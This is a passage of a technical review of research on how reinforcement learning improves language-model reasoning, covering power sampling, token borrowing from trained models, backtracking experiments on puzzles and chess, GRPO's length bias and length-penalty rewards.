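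3. It accepts or rejects the rewrite.
4. After ten rewrites, the base model adds another 192 tokens and the process repeats, until the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The acceptance rule is the Metropolis–Hastings rule given earlier, with the power distribution as the target. Its first ratio is the new text's probability under the base model divided by the old text's, with both raised to the fourth power. The second ratio corrects for some rewrites being proposed more often than others.

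In the earlier example, the base model opens the 3-5-7 puzzle with 3 × 7 = 21 with probability 0.4 and otherwise goes to 35, then adds or subtracts 3. Suppose the current text is 5 × 7 = 35, 35 + 3 = 38, and the sampler rewrites it from the beginning as 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. The new text has a probability of 0.4 and the old one 0.3, so the first ratio is about 3.2. Low-temperature rewriting produces the new text 16% of the time and the old one 42% of the time, so the second ratio is about 2.5. Their product is 8, so the sampler always accepts this move, but it accepts the reverse move only one time in eight. If it always rewrote from the start, it would spend 61% of its time on 26, as the power distribution requires. If the cut falls at the second step, the sampler keeps 5 × 7 = 35 and can only exchange 38 for 32.

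Karan and Du compared the sampler's results on MATH-500 with those of GRPO models trained on similar problems:

| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling comes within four points of GRPO. But low-temperature sampling, which has no accept-or-reject step, accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points the first model gains and 13.0 of the 20.8 points the second gains.

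On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling beat GRPO with all three models. The largest lead was with Phi, which scored 73.2% with power sampling and 13.4% after GRPO. That lead is better evidence about the training run than about the sampler, because GRPO had lowered Phi's score from 21.3%.

The GRPO models' responses were also much shorter than the long traces of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. On MATH-500, the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 671 tokens per response, compared with 600 for its base model and 679 for power sampling. The experiment therefore compares a sampler with a mathematics model that RLVR has improved but that may do little of the extended backtracking that led people to describe reasoning models as searching.

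### Do the samplers sample?

Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It must also finish each rewrite before starting the next. Several groups tried to make it more efficient in 2026.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the rewriting with sequential Monte Carlo. The program extends 64 partial responses in parallel at a temperature of 1/4. At each token, it multiplies a response's weight by the sum of the fourth powers of the base model's next-token probabilities. This factor is 0.125 if the model gives two tokens 50% each and 0.66 if it gives one of them 90%, so responses gain relative weight where the base model is confident. Every 64 tokens, if a few responses hold most of the weight, the program copies those and drops others. With Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 71.5% on MATH-500 and took 1.6 times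 as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28 times for the original power sampler. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates how each candidate token's possible continuations should change its probability, and cuts the delay more than tenfold.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu kept the original algorithm but changed where it cuts. If a 3,000-token proof starts an induction argument at token 60, a uniformly random cut falls early enough to change that choice only 2% of the time, and the other rewrites change only details. Their sampler cuts more often at positions where the base model's next-token entropy has just jumped, which tend to be where several continuations are plausible. A correction in the acceptance rule preserves the target distribution. They proved, for a simplified model of reasoning as a tree, that the number of rewrites needed grows with the number of decisions in a response, not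 with its length. Their sampler beat the uniform version on four benchmarks, including AIME 2026.

Talwar and colleagues found that, with realistic amounts of computing, the three earlier samplers don't reach the power distribution. Each ends up searching for likely text instead of sampling. As α rises, the likelihood ratio dominates the acceptance rule, and the Metropolis–Hastings sampler turns into a hill climber that accepts little except more likely text and then gets stuck. In Power-SMC, the 64 responses soon have such unequal weights that they are equivalent to only about eight equally weighted ones, and by the end they descend from just six distinct beginnings. *Scalable Power Sampling* bases its estimates on averages of quantities so unequal that the largest one determines the result.

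A plain search for likely text should then do nearly as well. Talwar and colleagues tried best-of-N selection, which draws 16 low-temperature responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model on MATH-500, this scored 67.2%, against 63.1% for low-temperature sampling alone and 70.6% for Power-SMC. A variant that kept and duplicated the four most likely partial responses every 64 tokens reached 70.0%, about nine tenths of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this variant scored below low-temperature sampling with all three models, and Power-SMC gained little or nothing.

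Azizi and colleagues had reported a wider gap between best-of-N and Power-SMC, 67.0% to 71.5%, with 64 full responses. They ranked responses by total log-probability, which penalises longer responses. In Talwar and colleagues' experiment, ranking by the total gave only 62.6%, so the choice of score may explain part of the disagreement. A fair comparison also has to match compute. When Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu gave best-of-N at least as many tokens as their own sampler, it still scored lower in most settings.

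Talwar and colleagues tested the target itself using their models trained to match the power distribution. After this training, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA, higher than with any of the samplers. Phi scored 43.6% on MATH-500, above low-temperature sampling but three points below Power-SMC, and did not improve on GPQA. The Qwen base model collapsed into the very short responses mentioned in the previous section. Part of the samplers' success therefore depends on their inaccuracy, since they avoid this collapse only because they fail to reach their target.

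### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

The experiments so far mostly measure how much accuracy a sampler can reach. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several explanations for the gain from training, using the same models and problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without first fine-tuning it on examples. They tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, drawing 16 responses to each with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then changed only how the base model generated text, to see how much of the 9.32-point gain each change would recover.

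Power sampling, with Karan and Du's settings for α and the number of rewrites, brought no consistent gain. On AIME 2025 it scored 13.75%, better than ordinary sampling's 9.58% but about the same as the 13.33% from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. On the three earlier years it matched ordinary sampling at 10.00%, below greedy decoding's 11.11%. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it did worse than both other methods on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

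The next method takes some tokens from the trained model. At every step, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If they have the same most likely token, the program samples from the base model as usual. If they differ, the program writes the trained model's most likely token, and both models continue from there. In a response to the 3-5-7 puzzle, the most likely token after "35 − 3 = 32" might be "So" for the base model and "Wait" for the trained model. The program would write "Wait", and the base model would usually generate what follows.

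The method recovered 90.5% of the gain, reaching 18.44% accuracy, although only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model. The 95% confidence interval for the recovery is wide, from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the method recovered 86% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family.

The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so four percent is roughly 250 borrowed tokens per response. Each borrowed token changes the text that the base model continues from. The responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's own and almost as long as the trained model's.

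All 1,920 responses began with "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with that word and let it generate the rest freely. Accuracy rose to 13.23%, which is 35% of the gain. They cite related work by Sophie Wang and others, who found that opening cues drawn from training data can recover much of the gain from reinforcement learning. The word probably leads the base model to continue in the style of reasoning traces it has seen. Extending the opening to "Alright, I" gave 11.61%, but the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, so the difference between the two openings may be noise.

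The later borrowed tokens contributed more, adding 5.2 points to the accuracy reached with "Alright" alone. A control experiment kept the opening and the same rule for finding disagreements, but used the base model's most likely token at those points. Its accuracy was 14.74%, so most of the later gain comes from the trained model's choice of token, and only a little from no longer sampling at random.

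Zhang and colleagues wrote rules to insert words like "Wait" into the base model's responses without consulting the trained model, and none improved accuracy. The trained model used "Wait" 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times. One rule forced "Wait" when the base model began a section heading straight after a formula, where the trained model often paused. Accuracy fell to 4.48%. Another forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. Accuracy under this rule was 6.25%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. Forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening reduced accuracy to 0.26%. Gentler rules, which only made the prefix "Re" (as in "Re-check") more likely, brought no improvement.

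They also classified the 9,099 borrowed tokens that changed the text in 38 successful responses to problems the base model had failed every time. Ordinary changes of wording made up 74.7% of them, while opening words, pauses and "Re" prefixes made up only 2.6%. In one response, the trained model's "Wait" came right after a total of 809 and led into a check for double counting. A rule that applies after every formula interrupts sound and faulty reasoning alike. These tests cover only fixed rules, though, and a learned rule might do better.

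### More attempts with the borrowed tokens

Token replacement also bears on the pass@k dispute, because it keeps more of the base model's variety. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model wrote 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the combination 9.7. In a separate run with hundreds of samples per problem, Zhang and colleagues measured these success rates:

| AIME 2022–2025 (%) | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
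|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Token replacement | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The base model caught up with the trained model at 256 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. At that point, token replacement led the trained model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). It led the base model by about as much, but that interval just included zero. Mixing whole responses, with each attempt drawn from the trained model with probability 0.92 and otherwise from the base model, matched token replacement on pass@1 but reached only 61.5% on pass@256.

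Each method gets the same number of attempts in these comparisons, but each token replacement attempt takes about twice as much computing because it runs both models at every step. The trained model gained 4.3 points when its attempts doubled from 128 to 256, and another doubling might close much of the gap.

Even so, a trained model's choices can help the base model solve more problems when the base model does most of the writing. The trained model's poor pass@k at large k therefore doesn't mean that its choices are useful only for problems it can solve itself. The result doesn't prove that training created reasoning paths the base model lacked, because combining the models is a third way of generating text, and 256 attempts reveal only part of what any of the three can produce.

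### Why MATH-500 and AIME give different answers

Karan and Du found that power sampling nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500, while Zhang and colleagues found almost no gain from it on AIME. Some of the difference comes from the baselines. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling recovers 87% of GRPO's gain when measured from ordinary sampling at temperature 1, but 61% when measured from low-temperature sampling. Zhang and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.6 for their baseline and trained their models on a different set of problems. Even on MATH-500, they found that power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain.

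Problem difficulty also matters. Qwen3-4B-Base solves 71% of MATH-500 on an average attempt, so its most likely response to one of those problems is often right, and favouring likely text makes it right more often. On AIME it succeeds 10% of the time, so its most likely response is usually wrong and favouring it doesn't help. The MATH-500 results fit this explanation. In eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems and ordinary sampling solved 408, and power sampling solved only two that ordinary sampling did not. Power sampling made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Wen and colleagues add that some MATH-500 problems may have been in the pretraining data of the earlier Qwen2.5 models, in which case the most likely response could be a remembered solution.

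Length is another obstacle. The sampler has only ten rewrites per block, so it seldom returns to an early decision in a response of several thousand tokens. On AIME, it also raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Once a text starts repeating itself, each further repetition is highly predictable, so a search for likely text can get trapped in a loop.

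If AIME problems are so difficult that the base model's likely responses are wrong, even a perfect sampler would fail. If the problem is only that the sampler can't cope with long responses, a better one might succeed, and the gains that Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu report on AIME 2026 suggest some room for improvement. A model trained to match the power distribution could help distinguish these explanations, but Talwar and colleagues tested theirs only on MATH-500 and GPQA, with responses of at most 1,564 tokens.

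### What equal accuracy can show

A sampler that matches a trained model's accuracy shows that the base model's probabilities contain enough information to reach that accuracy without a reward. This is a substantial finding about base models but weak evidence about what the trained model does, because very different sets of responses can have the same average score. In Karan and Du's data, the GRPO responses cluster around the highest likelihoods under the base model, while those from power sampling are more spread out and keep solving more problems with repeated attempts. Azizi and colleagues found the same with Power-SMC, which solved about 98% of MATH-500 problems within 16 attempts, compared with about 90% for GRPO.

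The procedures also differ in where revision happens. A power sampler deletes the text it replaces, so the finished response contains no record of the other attempts. A reasoning model writes its response once, so an abandoned attempt stays in the trace and can influence what comes next. So even if their final answers matched perfectly, this would not show that a trace carries out Metropolis–Hastings.

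Token replacement gives more specific evidence because it shows which token choices produce the improvement. The small share of tokens replaced partly fits the reward-tilting account. Under ideal tilting, a token's probability changes only as much as the token affects the chance of eventual success. At most points in a solution, the plausible next tokens have nearly the same effect on that chance, so the trained and base models should usually agree. But tilting doesn't explain why one paraphrase would replace another, and three quarters of the replacements that Zhang and colleagues classified were changes of wording. Some of these changes may matter in ways that are hard to see, while others are probably side effects of training, such as a general shift in style.

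The trained model's advantage also seems to come more from what it writes at difficult points than from finding them. Zhang and colleagues built a classifier that used the base model's uncertainty and a few similar measurements to predict where the base and trained models' next-token probabilities would differ most. Given one such position and one other, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. When they restricted power sampling to the positions the classifier picked out, accuracy on AIME was still only 9.84%.

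They suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved the model's sense of when its reasoning has gone wrong. They also propose an experiment to test a related idea, that training teaches a model when to use habits it already has. The trained model would supply only the reflective words, such as "Wait", at the places it chooses, and the base model would write the rest. The result would be compared with that of a rule that inserts the words equally often. If the trained model's timing matters, its "Waits" should raise accuracy.

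## Training experiments that change the examples or the reward

In theory, an ideally trained model depends only on the starting model's probabilities and the reward. Researchers can change either one and train again. By adding examples before reinforcement learning, they can see which habits a model needs at the outset and how training on the reward then changes them. Changing the reward gives more direct evidence of the objective a model has learned. Every comparison takes a complete training run, so most of these experiments use small models and puzzles.

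Experiments that change the training examples go back to *Stream of Search* (2024), by Kanishk Gandhi and others. They ran search algorithms on Countdown puzzles, wrote out the states the algorithms visited as text, including dead ends, and trained a language model on this text. The model learned to search within a single response, without an outside program tracking the search tree. Later experiments test how much searching a model needs to see in its training examples, and whether it keeps searching the same way once training rewards only correct answers.

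### The habits a model starts with

In their later work on Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way, using PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Both models solved very few puzzles at first. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to rise, reaching about 60% by step 250, while Llama reached about 30%.

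To explain the difference, they counted four behaviours in the models' responses: backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining. In the 3-5-7 puzzle, subgoal setting would be deciding to get close to 26 first. Backward chaining would be starting from the target and working out that 26 − 5 is 21, so the 3 and the 7 have to make 21. Even before training, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did. It also showed them more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which seldom backtracked.

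Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that turns up in successful responses, and Llama may have started with too little of it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero did not have this problem. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some of its answers when Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave it 500 mathematics problems in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the explanation by priming Llama, which means fine-tuning it on example traces before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples, with a chosen mix of behaviours in each set. After priming with sets that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had. Of the two control sets without reasoning, one had empty traces and the other had traces filled with placeholder tokens to the same length as the real ones. Llama stayed at 30% to 35% with both, so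 the extra length did not explain the improvement. Priming with empty traces harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had started with.

Which behaviours survived reinforcement learning depended on the mix in the examples. When the examples showed all four, backtracking and verification became more common during training, while subgoal setting and backward chaining faded. But either of the latter two survived when the examples paired it with backtracking alone. Evidently the reward doesn't reinforce each behaviour by a fixed amount, and a behaviour may fade because another one does the same job.

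The priming examples were Countdown solutions, so Llama might have learned the game from them and not just the four behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues therefore continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected to contain more of these behaviours, and Llama again caught up with Qwen.

### Wrong answers and mismatched questions

The most surprising test primed Llama with traces that showed the right behaviours but ended in wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, the model did as well as when it was primed on traces with correct answers. This fits the reward-tilting account, in which priming only supplies the starting probabilities. As long as the primed model sometimes answers correctly, the reward can separate good answers from bad ones during reinforcement learning.

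In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much the same with a model's own mistakes. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on eight types of puzzle, collected its traces, and used either the successful or the failed ones to prepare a fresh copy of the model for the same training. The model produced no successful traces on Sudoku. On six of the other seven types, failed traces moved the final accuracy in the same direction as successful ones.

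They then shuffled their best examples of backtracking so that each question came with the trace and answer of another. Every trace still had the form of a good search, but the training achieved very little. On Countdown and Arc 1D, a puzzle about finding the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells, the reward stalled after 60 to 80 updates. In one Countdown trace from a model trained this way, a line of arithmetic fails and the model goes back a step. It then writes that the new total matches the problem and submits an expression that it never worked out.

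That trace looks like a search but has nothing to do with the answer. The wrong examples that did help were at least attempts at the question they came with. A model seems to need examples that show it how to work on the given problem, and reinforcement learning can make up for a wrong result more easily than for a trace about something else.

### One long search or many short attempts

Backtracking uses tokens that a model could instead use for separate attempts. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches with equal compute. They trained small models from scratch, so habits from pretraining could not affect the results.

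The CountDown experiment used puzzles with four numbers, which have 1,152 possible search paths. A depth-first search program attempted 500,000 puzzles and solved 57%. A 17-million-parameter "backtracking" model learned to reproduce the program's full traces, and a "direct" model of the same size learned only the correct path from each successful trace. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long trace, while the direct model wrote many short answers and got credit if any of them was right. Long traces take more compute per token because the model has to process all the earlier tokens to generate each new one.

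The direct model did better on CountDown at every budget, but the backtracking model did better on hard Sudoku boards, which had only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

Some of the difference came from the examples. On Sudoku the search program solved 98% of the boards, so a model that copied it still had plenty of room to improve. On CountDown a faithful copy could not solve much more than 57% of the puzzles, and the backtracking model copied the program fairly closely, tending to hit many dead ends on the same puzzles. Making it larger, up to 144 million parameters, didn't help, while the direct model kept improving with size and solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts. A mixture of 32 breadth-first and depth-first strategies gave the backtracking model better examples, but it still did worse than the direct model.

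Search depth also mattered. A four-number CountDown puzzle takes three moves, but a Sudoku board can take about 60. If each move is right 95% of the time, three in a row succeed 86% of the time and 60 in a row less than 5%. Backtracking keeps the correct moves made before a mistake, which a fresh attempt would discard.

Qin and colleagues brought the backtracking model about level with the direct one on CountDown by leaving the last step of the search out of the training traces, so that the model had to work out that step without writing it down. The model could evidently look a step ahead silently, and training on complete traces had taught it to write down work it didn't need to. A trace can therefore contain more search than the model needs, or less than it actually performs.

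Qin and colleagues then trained both CountDown models with GRPO on puzzles they had already seen. The backtracking model's accuracy rose to nearly 70% when it could write 4,096 tokens, well above that of the program it had learned from. The puzzles it solved with a given number of mistakes also overlapped less with the program's, so it had changed how it searched. The direct model's accuracy rose to about 42% on its first attempt, but further attempts now added little. It had become reliable on puzzles it could already solve within 64 attempts and had lost much of its variety.

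The same reward can encourage more searching within each response without preserving variety across responses. Suppose two routes look equally promising and only one of them works. A direct model, which tries one route per response, succeeds half the time whether it always picks the same route or alternates between them, so its average reward does not depend on variety across responses. A backtracking model that tries both routes in one response always succeeds, so the reward strongly favours variety within the response. Pass@k at large k can therefore fall, as Yue and colleagues reported for larger models, even as the model searches more within each trace.

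### How much backtracking to demonstrate

Cai and colleagues varied the number of mistakes in the examples. A one-backtrack example for the 3-5-7 puzzle would compute 3 × 7 = 21 and 21 − 5 = 16, note that 16 is wrong, go back to 21 and add 5. They fine-tuned three models on such examples and then trained them by reinforcement learning, with these results:

| Accuracy after training (%) | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
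|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D, Qwen 3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Arc 1D, Qwen 7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Arc 1D, Llama 3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown, Qwen 3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown, Qwen 7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown, Llama 3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku, Qwen 3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku, Qwen 7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
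| Sudoku, Llama 3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

They conclude that harder puzzles call for more backtracking in the examples. The Countdown result is the firmest, since one backtrack was best for all three models and also for the newer Qwen3.5-2B. The Sudoku results are more erratic. The smaller Qwen model scored zero when trained on examples with one backtrack and again with ten, which looks more like failed training runs than a smooth effect of the examples.

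On Countdown, the smaller Qwen model scored 47.9% with reinforcement learning alone, nine points more than when it was first trained on flawless solutions. Its responses averaged about 440 tokens without any examples and about 110 with the flawless ones, so it had probably learned to stick with its first attempt. Examples with one backtrack worked best. After training on them, the model averaged about 800 tokens per response, many times the length of a typical example, so it probably backtracked far more than once.

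Qin and colleagues found similar figures after GRPO, nearly 70% for the backtracking model and 42% for a single answer from the direct model, although their models had less than a hundredth as many parameters. The two groups appear to disagree about whether backtracking helps on Countdown only because Cai and colleagues score one response per puzzle, whereas the direct model's advantage in Qin and colleagues' experiment came from having many responses per puzzle.

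The evidence is more limited outside puzzles. Cai and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on competition mathematics. It scored 20.8% when trained on standard solutions and 25.7% when trained on versions with one mistake and a recovery from it added. But a much stronger model had rewritten the second set, and its style of explanation may have helped as much as the backtracking.

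### Chess models whose traces are search trees

In most of these experiments, pretraining or a solver's fixed strategy limits what one can conclude about reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled every stage of training by training models on chess instead of language. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, using a vocabulary of 81 tokens and four tokens per move.

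Shen and colleagues wrote their example traces as search trees. For each position, a pretrained model proposed eight first moves and played out about eight continuations of each, typically five moves long. The researchers merged continuations that began with the same moves into a tree and wrote it out in depth-first order, one line of play after another. Stockfish, a chess engine, picked the best continuation, which they added at the end as the answer. If capital letters stand for the player's moves and lowercase letters for the opponent's, a short trace might be "A b C, A d E, F g", followed by the answer F. This tree branches at its root into A and F, and A branches again into the opponent's replies, b and d.

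Such a trace contains no "wait" and no verdict on any line, so if the model judges the candidates, it does so without writing that down. But anyone can rebuild the search tree from it exactly, without interpreting prose.

Reinforcement learning then used chess puzzles that each have a single correct line. The model wrote a trace, played its moves, and saw the opponent's reply after each one. GRPO gave it a reward of 1 if all its moves were right and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on the first attempt kept rising, but in models larger than the smallest, which had 20 million parameters, pass@16 hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly. A model's performance after this training depended heavily on its pretraining. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the models that had predicted human moves best generally solved the most puzzles.

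#### An imperfect fit to sharpening

Shen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning had simply sharpened the fine-tuned model through a power transformation, like the one behind the power distribution. For a 50-million-parameter model, they estimated the probability of every legal move in a position before and after reinforcement learning, averaging over 128 traces. If reinforcement learning had only sharpened the model, a single exponent α would turn the old probabilities into the new ones in every position.

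The best-fitting exponent grew from 1.05 after 50 steps to 1.35 after 750, so the model became sharper on average. But applying that exponent to the old probabilities closed only 17% of the gap between the old model and the new one. Using a separate exponent for each position raised the typical figure to 49%, though the middle half of positions ranged from 8% to 93%.

They also plotted new log-probabilities against old ones, a version of the straight-line test for telling sharpening from tilting. The line accounted for 68% of the variation early in training and 56% later. Both figures are higher than 17%, but much of the fit comes from what training did not change, since an unchanged model would score 100% on this measure.

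The test covers single moves, not whole responses. Under a power distribution over complete responses, the probability of a move is a sum over the many traces that lead to it, and these sums need not follow any single exponent. So the poor fit is evidence against uniform sharpening of the model's choice of move, but it doesn't rule out sharpening of its responses as a whole.

#### Three ways in which probability moved

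Shen and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct move in each position to see what had happened instead. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's top three and became more likely, which they call ground-truth amplification. On harder puzzles, two other changes became more common. In tail discovery, a correct move with less than 5% probability rose into the top three. In wrong-mode amplification, the correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's most probable wrong move became more likely.

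Reinforcement learning can raise the correct move to first place while a wrong move in the same position also stays likely. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move. Fine-tuning on traces spread the probability over many moves. During reinforcement learning, the correct move rose from near the bottom to first place, but a different wrong move also kept a large share of the probability.

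Neither simple theory allows for all of these results. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so it can't bring a new move into the top three. Ideal tilting can, but it lowers the probability of every wrong move, so it rules out wrong-mode amplification. However, the results come from test puzzles, which the tilting formula doesn't cover. A model that has learned to prefer a certain kind of move because it often wins will sometimes choose that kind of move in puzzles where it is wrong.

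A "tail" move with a 4% chance of appearing in a response still turns up in 28% of groups of eight responses, which is often enough for GRPO to reinforce it if the rest of the solution is also right. The discovered moves differ strikingly from those the fine-tuned model favours, but reinforcement learning could have produced them without finding any move that the model had never tried.

#### Wider search, hardly deeper

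Shen and colleagues analysed the rebuilt trees for one model of 20 million parameters and one of 50 million. The trees became wider, with more branches for their depth, while their maximum depth stayed about the same or fell slightly. Both the candidate moves and the predicted replies improved by Stockfish's ranking, but the replies improved less. The models also became more likely to include the correct move in the trace and to play the best of the moves they had considered.

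Meanwhile, the traces followed the strict depth-first order of the examples less closely, and the model returned more often to lines it had already covered. Qin and colleagues' backtracking model had similarly moved away from its depth-first examples. In both cases, the algorithm that wrote the examples described the model poorly after reinforcement learning.

The models still searched shallowly after training. Shen and colleagues checked whether a tree contained the player's correct moves up to a given point in the solution. Training made this more common at every depth, but the gains shrank rapidly as depth increased. After 1,000 training steps, few of the larger model's traces covered even the first four moves, counting both sides. Reasoning models also search shallowly in four-in-a-row, so the problem may not be specific to chess.

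The reward should have encouraged depth, since a single wrong move lost the whole point. But the example lines were only about five moves long, and a model that sees the opponent's actual reply can sometimes find its next move without having looked ahead. Both may have worked against this. Adding a candidate first move may also be easier to learn than extending a line, because each further move has to be plausible for the rest of the line to be useful.

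Shen and colleagues also found that, in the 50-million-parameter model, the entropy of the chosen move fell by nearly half during training, while the entropy of the tokens in the trace fell by only 8%. The model's search stayed almost as varied as before, but its choice of move became much more predictable. Final answers alone would not reveal this difference. These results come from models with a tiny vocabulary and puzzles with one right answer. When the group trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, they confirmed the link between pretraining and later accuracy but did not examine the model's search.

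### A length bias in GRPO

All the rewards so far depended on the answer, with at most a small bonus for format, and none favoured long traces. Responses still often grow longer during training. Liu and colleagues traced part of this growth to a division in GRPO's formula, though people have taken it as a sign that models learn to reason more carefully.

GRPO averages over each response by dividing by its length. Leaving clipping aside, the weight of each token in response i is

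$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

where A_i is the response's advantage and |y_i| its length in tokens. With an advantage of −1, training penalises each token of a 500-token wrong answer by 0.002 and each token of a 5,000-token wrong answer by 0.0002.

This affects whether the model keeps going. Suppose a model has written nearly 500 tokens on a problem it will get wrong either way. It can answer now, or write "Wait" and fail after 5,000 tokens. Training pushes down the probability of answering now ten times as hard as the probability of "Wait", so "Wait" becomes more likely even though it didn't improve the result. With equal weights, the two pushes would cancel out on average.

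For right answers, the bias favours brevity instead, because each token of a short correct response gets a larger boost than each token of a long one. The lengthening should therefore appear mainly in wrong responses. Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), that doesn't divide by length. With it, wrong responses no longer kept getting longer, and accuracy held up.

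Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always or nearly never solves. With one success in 16 responses, the division multiplies the advantages by about 4, compared with 2 when half succeed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these methods, describes Dr. GRPO alongside two other fixes, DAPO and RLOO. DAPO removes the length bias within a group by weighting all its tokens equally.

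Other experiments support the diagnosis. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that models trained on both right and wrong responses write longer outputs than models trained only on right responses, even with a simpler method based on repeated fine-tuning. However, the bias doesn't seem to affect every result. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training only on successes with training only on failures, and finds the same pattern in accuracy with the corrected formula as with the original.

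A rise in how often a model writes "wait" is therefore weak evidence that training reinforced checking because it helped. Some of the rise may come from how the update is calculated. Switching from GRPO to PPO doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues found the same division in several popular open-source versions of PPO, although it isn't part of the algorithm's definition. They also found that R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than its base model did, but that responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. The accuracy comparison is limited, though, because a model may reflect most on the problems it finds hardest.

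### Putting a price on length

If a formula can make traces longer by accident, a reward can shorten them on purpose. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each problem. They then trained it with GRPO on the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,\times\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|$$

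where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and n is the length of the response. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. A correct answer is worth about 3,300 tokens of deviation, so beyond that point the model does better to be wrong at the right length.

A second version treats the target as a limit. Wrong answers earn nothing, and correct ones earn more the further they stay under the limit, up to a maximum of 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5. This rewards the model for stopping early when it can.

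On mathematics problems, the trained models missed the requested lengths by about 3% on average, and accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the length. The version with exact targets scored about one percentage point below a model that Aggarwal and Welleck trained the same way but without a length term. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than a method that cuts the trace off or inserts "Wait" to reach the desired length.

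Aggarwal and Welleck counted words associated with different kinds of reasoning to see what the model gave up when it had less room. Relative to length, words for self-correction and verification were about twice as common in traces of 4,096 tokens as in traces of 512. Because the longer traces are eight times as long, they contain roughly 16 times as many of these words in total. Most words associated with exploring other approaches became relatively less common in the longer traces, but "Alternatively" became more common. When its length is limited, the model seems to cut back on checking more than on the rest of its reasoning. But these are only word counts, and they would miss any checks the model doesn't write out.

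The model kept some of its advantage even with short traces. At around 720 tokens per response, the version with a limit averaged 46.2% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for an ordinary Qwen model of similar size with no reasoning training and about the same response length. So the benefit of training doesn't come entirely from long traces with many second thoughts.

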